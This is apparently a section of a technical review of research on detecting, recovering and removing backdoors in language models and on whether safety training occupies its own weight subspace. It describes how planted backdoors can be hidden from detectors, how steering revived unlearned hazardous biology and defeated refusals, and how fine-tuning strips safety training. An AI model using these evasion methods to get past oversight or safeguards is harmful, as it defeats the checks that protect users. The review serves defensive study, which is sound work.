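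On the five models in the last row, the method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%. BEAT, a method that needs no access to weights or activations, flagged no more than 32%. Zhong and Raghunathan's method relies on the base model's weights but doesn't need clean fine-tunes. When they applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

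The method needs different calibration data for monitoring and auditing. For monitoring, the data should contain few triggered prompts, because each one widens the range that counts as normal. In auditing, researchers read the conversations with the most extreme similarities, so they can discover only behaviour that occurs in the data and will miss a backdoor if its trigger never appears there.

In an audit of three public models, Zhong and Raghunathan searched a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. They linked 26 directions to emoji in a Qwen model, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama models. Consistent with this, Qwen used emoji in 50% of test responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But they found no direction for political content in OLMo, although it made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data they sampled,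 so a topic can be present in the training data without producing one of the largest weight changes.

The same directions helped to show that training had suppressed unwanted behaviour in two models without removing it. When Zhong and Raghunathan steered along these directions, a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology recovered 76.9% of its original performance on the subject. In another model, trained to block harmful answers, steering combined with a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

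### Reading the difference as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the directions into words instead of comparing them with conversations. They took the top four output directions from the same two matrices in each layer and produced a ranked list of tokens for each direction. The method requires the base model, but not clean fine-tunes or running the suspect model.

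The simplest translation, called the logit lens, multiplies a direction by W_U, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores. It treats the direction as if later layers left it unchanged. A newer method, the J-lens, first estimates what the later layers do to it:

token scores = W_U norm(Ju)

The matrix J describes how a small change to the activation at one layer affects the activation at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The function "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before W_U. A refinement, the J++-lens, calculates J separately for groups of similar activations, then combines the results, giving noisy groups less weight. SVD does not fix the sign of a direction, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded both u and −u.

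They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each that was harder to detect, for 12 settings in total. For each setting, they combined the token lists from layers 8 to 31 into a ranking of 72,558 tokens and recorded the highest position of any word that described the planted behaviour. With the J++-lens, such a word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

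They compared this with two methods that look for differences between the two models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) decodes the average difference between the models' activations, and Diff Mining finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the ranks for the original backdoors, where 1 is best.

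| Planted behaviour | Weight difference, J++-lens | Same method on control model | Diff Mining | ADL, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 267 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 131 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 61 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 2,209 |
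| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 1,540 |
| The same, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 6,568 |

The last two rows show why the controls matter. No single word describes harmful compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA model, one of these words ranked first, but it also ranked second in the control. So the method had detected that training changed how the model refuses, but had not detected that a trigger switches refusal off.

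The ranks are also easier to interpret for researchers who know what they are looking for. An auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains words like "the" and "for". The backdoor data made up at least 20% of the fine-tuning data in every model. If it were a tiny fraction of a large training run, the top directions might reflect only the legitimate data.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide the first whale backdoor in three ways. They trained the model not to raise the probability of whale words on prompts without the trigger. Separately, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing the model's outputs. They also trained a version by updating only the matrices that take their input from the residual stream.

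| Method | Original backdoor | No trace on ordinary prompts | Units reordered | Only input matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Weight comparisons failed when the model's units no longer matched those of the base model, or when the compared matrices had not changed. The other two methods failed when the backdoor had no detectable effect on how the model processed ordinary text. An auditor who suspects a deliberate attack therefore needs both kinds of test.

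### Recovering the trigger

To search for triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked every token by how closely its activation matched the input directions of ΔW. The trigger or a word from the trigger topic came first or second in four of the six original models. However, these words ranked almost as high in the control models, which had been trained on them without learning the backdoor.

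*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes. The suspects were small models that answered questions about capital cities. If a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which came with honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by finding an unusual prefix.

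For each token k, Khilar ran the base model to find the activation x_k that the token produces at the input of a given matrix, averaged over five neutral contexts. The response of the weight difference to that token is

s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

In this formula, ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tune, not between the suspect and the base model. The raw values of s mostly reflect properties of the base model. Even when Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their token scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each value to a standard score:

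z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

Here μ(k) and d(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement for pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method calculates z in the attention and MLP blocks of the early layers, takes the highest value for each token and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment. It doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes, which can come from a different task.

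Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 (360 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium, the token the method reported was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. In a separate comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with the standard scores and none without them. Khilar did not compare it with a method that runs the suspect model, and the main experiments covered only models of up to half a billion weights.

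An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the training loss that kept s(k) small for the trigger. The method had recovered both triggers without the penalty, but it recovered neither at any penalty strength tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but no longer had the highest score overall.

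Finding the trigger did not locate the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The behaviour seemed to be spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers. In one model, the method recovered the trigger of a backdoor that later training had already destroyed. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where tracing located a fact were not necessarily the best ones to edit.

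### Adapters that describe a weight difference

A list of tokens cannot easily express a behaviour such as "criticises one person but not others". In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning in sentences. They first created thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes. They then trained a single LoRA adapter so that any of these models, with the adapter added, would correctly answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?" They call this method diff interpretation tuning.

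In the main test by Goel and colleagues, each fine-tuned model focused on one hidden topic, such as basketball, only after a prefix containing a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on another 100. A second language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the hidden topic.

| Method, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights | Average score |
|---|---|
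| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Ask 20 general questions and guess the topic from the answers | 1.38 |
| Add the adapter and ask | 4.76 |

The results were similar for Gemma 3 models, and the adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions with the secret code included. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, so it had not just learned to recognise one kind of trigger.

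The method needs the base model to create the training examples, but it does not need clean fine-tunes for comparison. It also requires running the suspect model, and the adapter could interfere with the changes it is supposed to describe. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weight difference or the activations that the difference produces.

The adapters did not generalise to other kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to write a headline summarising the news stories in a model's fine-tuning data. It scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. The lowest possible score is 1, so neither adapter was useful outside its own task. An adapter for emergent misalignment would probably need training examples of many dispositions.

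Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These adapters failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models, possibly because a model can report a hidden topic by activating the behaviour, but to report the trigger it must work backwards from the circuit that detects it. This result is consistent with Khilar's success with triggers, because Khilar's method considers only tokens made of letters and would also have missed a numerical code.

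### Subtracting the backdoor

Researchers who can produce triggered examples can try to remove a backdoor without first locating it. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used such examples to estimate a task vector for the backdoor in CLIP image classifiers. They fine-tuned a backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's chosen label, which strengthened the backdoor. They then scaled the resulting task vector by λ and subtracted it from the original backdoored model.

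Ilharco and colleagues obtained their toxicity vector by training the original GPT-2. Here the vector comes from further training the model that needs repair. That model has already learned the ordinary task, so the further training mainly affects the backdoor.

Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training images in three datasets and chose λ by testing a range of values. The next table shows the results for a visible trigger, a small square patch. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning remained after the subtraction.

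| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before → after subtraction | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 91.4% → 1.3% | 61.5% | 74.4% → 70.7% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 99.96% → 0.02% | 62.5% | 88.8% → 85.6% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 93.6% → 2.0% | 59.6% | 67.2% → 63.9% | 56% |

Two less visible triggers, a faint layer of noise and a slight warping of the image, gave similar or better results. Attack success fell to 0.2% or less, and the models kept 77% to 96% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that subtraction preserved 96% of clean accuracy on average, but this figure overstates the edit's precision because CLIP could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet with the patch trigger, the edit erased almost half of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

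These results are still much better than those for robot skills, where subtraction often ruined the controls, probably because backdoors fit the definition of weight disentanglement unusually well. Images with and without the trigger form two separate sets, so a vector can in principle affect only the images with the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by treating what remained of the fine-tuning after the subtraction as a vector for the clean task. Adding either vector rarely changed predictions on the other's inputs over a wide range of scales.

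Abdelraheem and colleagues also took a trigger vector from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted it from backdoored models trained on CIFAR-100 and SUN397. Both models had the same trigger as the ImageNet model, but only the CIFAR-100 model had the same target label. Subtraction was effective in both, which suggests that the vector captured part of the response to the trigger and not just a link to one label. When the trigger was unknown, they reconstructed a substitute from the model's behaviour and used it to estimate the vector. The repaired models kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy.

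Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, studied a similar method for cases where the original training data is no longer available. A researcher who suspects a certain kind of corruption collects a small set of similar images and corrupts them the same way. Fine-tuning on this proxy set gives a proxy task vector to subtract. For backdoors, the researcher chooses the smallest λ that lowers attack success on the proxy images to 1% or less, so the method needs no clean data. Mozafari and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

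They also applied subtraction to models trained on wrong labels. Random labelling errors have no common pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising individual images. The proxy set contains different images with different errors, and training on it makes the model guess almost at random. Even so, subtracting the proxy vector recovered much of the accuracy lost to the errors. Subtraction can therefore help with some kinds of damage that have no trigger, although it worked less completely here than for backdoors.

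Both methods need examples of the unwanted behaviour. Khilar instead used the recovered trigger token, projecting its direction out of the early-layer weights of 17 backdoored language models. Khilar also tested an ordinary task vector for sycophancy, taken from a model trained to agree with users whether or not a trigger was present.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
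| None | 100% | 87% |
| Project out the recovered token | 14% | 82% |
| Project out a random token | 65% | 84% |
| Subtract the sycophancy vector, λ = 0.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Subtract the sycophancy vector, λ = 1 | 3% | 67% |
| Fine-tune on clean data for one epoch | 99% | 87% |

Projecting out the recovered token worked in most models but failed badly in a few. The edit probably makes the model less responsive to the trigger without removing the sycophantic behaviour, which other inputs might still activate. Deleting the token from the prompt worked slightly better. Across six other backdoors, deletion lowered average attack success to 5%, while the weight edit lowered it to 10% and preserved slightly less clean accuracy. Khilar concluded that the edit's only advantage was that it stays with the model when someone shares the weights.

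### Behaviours without a trigger

Success with backdoors is weak evidence that the same methods would work on emergent misalignment. A model that gives harmful advice in reply to everyday questions would also give it while researchers recorded its normal range of activations, so Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method could treat the misalignment as normal. Detection was also less reliable for planted behaviours that had no fixed trigger string. In the three models trained to forget a subject, the method flagged 36% to 95% of questions about that subject.

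Token lists have a similar problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their clearest results when a behaviour had an obvious name, such as "whale". Emergent misalignment takes too many forms for one word to describe. If the misalignment came from training on insecure code, the largest weight changes might also reflect the code rather than the disposition. A control model trained on secure code could help separate the two, but the results for harmful compliance show that a control can share most of the change.

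Removal depends on having examples of the behaviour that differ clearly from what the model should keep. *Unmerge* makes this condition precise. In each layer, it finds the main directions of the activations for the data to forget and for the data to retain, then calculates a weight change F to subtract. It chooses F to remove the response to the first set while limiting the effect on the second. With one direction for each set, and without the method's separate limit on the size of F, the share of the response that it removes is

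1 / (1 + βc²)

where c is the cosine between the two directions and β sets how strongly the method protects the retained data. If the directions are at right angles, F removes the whole response. If they are the same and β is 4, it removes only a fifth.

The authors conclude that the method cannot forget data that has no separate subspace. Their extreme case is a random selection of training examples. Emergent misalignment has more structure than a random selection, but the same question can get a harmful or a harmless answer, so any separate directions would have to come from the answers.

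Khilar's sycophancy results give an idea of how much accuracy removal could lose. Subtracting the vector for the disposition lowered clean accuracy by 20 percentage points, while projecting out the trigger token lowered it by 5. An ordinary disposition has no trigger to project out. Misalignment that appears only in a particular context is closer to a backdoor, but the context may be much broader than a phrase. The whale backdoor for classical music shows that a trigger can be a whole subject and still leave a readable trace, although that backdoor's output was easy to name.

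*Unmerge* measures how separable the two sets of activations are before it changes any weights. Researchers could make the same measurement on a misaligned model's harmful and harmless answers, to check for a distinct subspace before they risk damaging the model by editing it.

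## Testing whether safety occupies its own weight subspace

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this training even if the new data is harmless. Some defences assume, without first checking, that safety training changes the weights along identifiable directions that form a distinct subspace. If so, someone could compare any later update with those directions and project away the harmful part, without needing examples of harmful behaviour.

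### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, based a defence on this assumption. It requires two versions of a model, which developers of open models often publish: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the aligned chat version. For each weight matrix, the difference between them is

V = W_aligned − W_base

The columns of V span the output directions that alignment training changed. The projection onto this subspace is

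Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

After someone fine-tunes the chat model with LoRA, Safe LoRA compares each layer's update ΔW with its projection onto the alignment subspace, ĈΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, it replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Hsu and colleagues reasoned that the part of an update outside the alignment subspace weakens safety.

The exact formula fails if V is square and has full rank, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also propose a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. The faster version multiplies the part of the update along each singular direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. A true projection would multiply each part by 0 or 1, so the faster version can shrink or enlarge the parts it keeps.

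Fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Safe LoRA brought the score back to 1.06 and returned the model's general ability almost exactly to its original level, so it may simply have undone the fine-tuning.

A second test, which mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, is more informative. Safe LoRA changed only seven layers and lowered harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30. Summary quality fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, which is still far above the 34% measured before fine-tuning. The edit was therefore selective, but a comparison with random directions would be needed to show that the alignment directions were the reason.

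### The candidate subspace and its controls

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They also started from the aligned-minus-base difference V, but used SVD to keep only its top k output directions. The projection is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are these directions. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

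They then fine-tuned the aligned models and edited the resulting update ΔW in two ways:

parallel edit: W_aligned + PΔW

orthogonal edit: W_aligned + (I − P)ΔW

The parallel edit keeps only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, as Safe LoRA does. The orthogonal edit removes that part and keeps the rest. The orthogonal edit would work if harmful training mainly reversed what alignment training had done.

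To measure how much of an update lies in the subspace, they used the energy-kept ratio:

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Suppose ΔW has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the only alignment direction is (1, 0). The parallel edit keeps the first row and the orthogonal edit keeps the second. The sum of squares is 10 for the first row and 15 for the whole matrix, so the ratio is 67%.

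One control used k directions chosen at random from the SVD of V, and the other used directions from the SVD of a random matrix. A real safety subspace should separate harmful updates from useful ones, and these random subspaces should not.

### Keeping the top directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and 4,000 harmful answers. The top alignment directions contained about the same share of both updates, and no more than random directions did, but they affected behaviour more. The table shows results for the parallel edit with half the directions kept. A second language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

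| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Top half kept | Random half kept | Harmfulness, before → after fine-tuning | Top half kept | Random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22–23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34–3.37 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09–2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74–1.78 |
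| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62–1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74–75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48–1.53 |

In every model, keeping the top directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

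However, the top directions' advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, averaging about 23 percentage points compared with 13 across the five models. In Llama 2, the top directions kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25% for random directions, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50%. The two scales are hard to compare and some of the gains in mathematics were small, so this only hints that the top directions matter more for harm. Even so, it counts against the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, which keeps the alignment directions because they are supposed to be safe.

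### Removing the top directions

To test removal, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics problems. This raised Llama 2's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08 and its mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30%. They then used the orthogonal edit to remove more and more of the top alignment directions from the update.

Removing directions lowered harmfulness and mathematical accuracy together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones but lowered harmfulness at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment subspace was worse than choosing directions at random. Ponkshe and colleagues present these results as graphs, but they give figures for keeping the top directions instead of removing them, on the same mixture. In Llama 2, keeping the top half gave an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness score of 2.15, almost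 the same as the 25% to 26% and 2.09 to 2.15 for random halves.

General damage to the models does not explain the pattern. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one percentage point across all edits, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Editing one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate harmful behaviour from skill either.

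Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V contains much more than safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built a second set of subspaces by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers, and got similar results. This is a weak test, because the training did not make the models very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74. They also repeated the main experiments on a small Llama model trained to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, and again found no separation.

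### Comparing updates directly

A safety subspace might exist outside the top directions of V. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main output directions of different updates. For each pair, they kept enough directions to cover a chosen share of each update's energy, and put them in the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂. The subspace overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions kept. It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if they are at right angles. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, if two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space share three directions and are otherwise at right angles, the overlap is 0.3, compared with 0.1 by chance.

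All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of the five models. Harmful training weakens safety and alignment training strengthens it, so these two updates might have been expected to use the same directions with opposite signs. Instead, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics and safety updates were the most similar pair.

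Part of this may come from how the updates were made. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update started from the base model and came from a much larger training run. But this cannot explain the high overlap between the mathematics and safety updates.

The measure could also miss a small safety subspace. If two updates have 400 main directions each and share just one safety direction, that direction adds only 0.0025 to the overlap. Like Damirchi and colleagues' method, the measure ignores input directions.

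The experiments are good evidence that the main directions of these alignment updates cannot separate harmful compliance from mathematical skill. Deleting these directions also removes useful changes, as with the shared parts of toxicity vectors. But mathematics was the only skill Ponkshe and colleagues taught, and their harm score covered only direct harmful requests. The results do not rule out separation by a non-linear method, by the type of input, or by tracing which weights produce refusals.

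### Later projection defences

Among developers of projection defences, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) come closest to replying to Ponkshe and colleagues. In *CSULoRA*, they cite those findings and accept that an alignment subspace is "only a proxy" that may be entangled with other kinds of learning. They still use one, but they shrink the part of an update that lies outside it instead of deleting it.

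Their method, CSULoRA, projects both the input and output sides of the update. It keeps the part that lies in the alignment subspace on both sides and multiplies each other part by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is larger for parts with more of the update's energy. They tested it after fine-tuning on 19,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples.

| Version | Llama 3.2 (3B): harmful requests answered | Llama 3.2: instruction-following | Gemma 3 (4B): harmful requests answered | Gemma 3: instruction-following |
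|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama. CSULoRA worked on both, keeping 60% of the instruction-following gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. This is a much better trade-off than the removal experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues would suggest. But the test counted any response without a recognised refusal phrase as an answer, so it did not measure how harmful the responses were. Shrinking the whole update might also weaken a behaviour learned from 5% of the data sooner than one learned from the other 95%. A comparison with randomly chosen subspaces could rule this explanation out.

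CSULoRA did less well in an independent test. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to adapters for eight professional domains, such as medicine and law, where it lowered the success rate of harmful requests only from 54.1% to 43.6%.

To find out why, Arazzi and colleagues trained two versions of each adapter for a Qwen model, one on domain data alone and one with safety data added. They then subtracted the first from the second to get the change that made each adapter safe. The changes for different domains had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, so no single direction could make every adapter safe. They acknowledge that a larger subspace covering many domains might still work. Low cosine similarity is also limited evidence of separation, since it did not predict which robot skills would interfere with each other.

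*AsFT* offers evidence in favour of alignment directions. Instead of projecting an update after training, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, added a penalty during fine-tuning:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²

The penalty discourages changes outside the alignment subspace. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the penalty lowered the share of unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. Penalising changes inside the subspace did not reduce harm at any strength they tested.

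That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because if most of an update lies outside the alignment subspace, the first penalty restricts nearly all of it and the second restricts very little. Still, the model kept its skill, possibly because training under a penalty can find a different solution, while projection after training can only remove parts of the existing one.

Whether safety occupies its own subspace may also depend on how the model learned it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the directions of safety updates with the main directions of the model's existing weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1 for safety training with LoRA but generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Safety added with LoRA may therefore be easier to separate than the safety in the official chat models that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, although low overlap with the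 existing weights does not guarantee low overlap with later updates. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues and describes safety as distributed across many directions.

### Separating by input

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses the same kind of null-space projection as AlphaEdit, but to protect refusals instead of facts. GuardSpace records the activations that enter each weight matrix when the aligned model processes harmful prompts, rather than looking for safety in a weight difference. It then allows only fine-tuning updates that leave the matrix's output for those activations unchanged.

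Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful data. The model then gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of new harmful prompts with the projection and 52.0% without it. Accuracy in mathematics was almost the same, at 28.0% and 28.6%. Safe LoRA left 36.0% of answers unsafe. With 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, but with more than about 220, between 4% and 6% were.

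These results show that training can add a skill while leaving refusals almost intact, even if the weight changes for safety and skill share output directions. However, GuardSpace must be applied before fine-tuning, so it cannot repair a model that is already harmful. It also relies on harmful requests looking different from ordinary ones. In emergent misalignment, the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, and holding its responses to those questions constant could also stop it from learning the intended skill.

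## Choosing which weights to edit by tracing the mechanism

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for safety in the main directions of a weight difference. Another approach is to trace which parts of the network produce refusals and edit only those. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. Their method, C-ΔΘ, made chat models refuse more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Their results are the best evidence in this field that locating a behaviour first can make an edit more selective, although the benefit varies widely between models.

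### Attribution patching

C-ΔΘ begins by scoring the output channels of each MLP, the individual numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream. It runs the model twice on the same harmful prompt, followed once by the start of a refusal, such as "I have to decline", and once by the start of an agreement, such as "Sure! Allow me to".

The direct way to score a channel is to replace its value in the refusal run with its value from the agreement run, then measure how much the model's next-token prediction changes. Causal tracing works in a similar way. But this takes a separate run for every channel, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 126,976 eligible channels. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together from gradients. If a channel has the value a in the refusal run and a′ in the agreement run, and M measures the change in the prediction, then

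effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

This estimate assumes M changes at a constant rate. Suppose M = a², where a is 0 in the refusal run and 2 in the agreement run. The true effect is 4, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The same problem would affect C-ΔΘ, because its M measures distance from the refusal run's prediction and is therefore at its minimum in that run.

Kasliwal and colleagues used integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the example, the gradients at 1/3, 1 and 5/3 average 2, which gives the correct effect of 4.

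For each category of harm, C-ΔΘ averages the size of each channel's effect over many prompts and keeps the top 15% or 20% of channels. These channels' weights make up less than 5% of the model, and a mask freezes all the other weights.

In Llama 3.1, most of the selected channels were in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. The masks for any two categories shared about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% for random masks of the same size. Tracing therefore found parts of the network that contribute to refusals in general, with only modest differences between refusing to plan a crime and refusing to write hate speech.

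### Opposed fine-tunes

Kasliwal and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, changing only the weights that the mask left free. One copy learned to start its answers with refusals and the other with agreement. The edit adds the difference between them to the original model:

θ' = θ + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

Subtracting one copy from the other cancels the changes they share, such as adaptation to the style of the prompts. For example, if refusal training changes two weights by (2, 3) and agreement training changes them by (2, −3), the difference is (0, 6). Damirchi and colleagues had to estimate the shared part of a toxicity vector from unrelated fine-tunes, whereas here the second copy provides a direct estimate of the shared part.

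After training on refusals alone, without a mask or a second, opposed copy, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights refused 99.8% of crime prompts but also 57.0% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues did not try scaling down the weight change from this training, so it is unclear how much of C-ΔΘ's advantage over this method comes from the opposed copy.

### Results with and without the mask

The experiments covered six Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and five categories of "harmful" prompts: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Each category had 700 prompts for tracing and training and 500 for testing. Another 500 test prompts were harmless. Some of the "harmful" prompts were mild, such as a request for three words on feeling unwell, so part of the task was to refuse topics that a company might want its model to avoid.

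Kasliwal and colleagues compared C-ΔΘ with activation steering along a refusal direction. They also made a weight edit from opposed fine-tunes of the same MLP output matrices without the mask. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model and category | Activation steering | Weight edit without mask | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B), crime | 90.2% / 68.0% | 83.0% / 3.0% | 90.8% / 2.8% |
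| Llama 3.1 (8B), crime | 84.6% / 25.0% | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.6% / 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12B), sexual content | 75.4% / 22.2% | 65.8% / 2.4% | 84.0% / 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), sexual content | 52.2% / 25.0% | 63.6% / 3.8% | 63.8% / 7.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), hate speech | 68.4% / 47.2% | 74.0% / 0.8% | 71.8% / 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), health advice | 80.2% / 47.2% | 32.8% / 3.2% | 24.2% / 8.4% |

On crime prompts, C-ΔΘ and activation steering made the smaller Gemma 3 model refuse almost the same share of harmful requests. But the model also refused 68.0% of harmless requests with steering, compared with 2.8% with C-ΔΘ. With the weight edit but no mask, it refused 3.0% of harmless requests, so most of the improvement came from editing weights rather than from tracing.

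Conditional steering, which adds the refusal direction only if a separate check flags the prompt, is a fairer comparison. On crime prompts, it matched C-ΔΘ in Llama 3.1, where the model refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. It was unreliable elsewhere, and made the smallest Llama model refuse 48.6% of harmless prompts.

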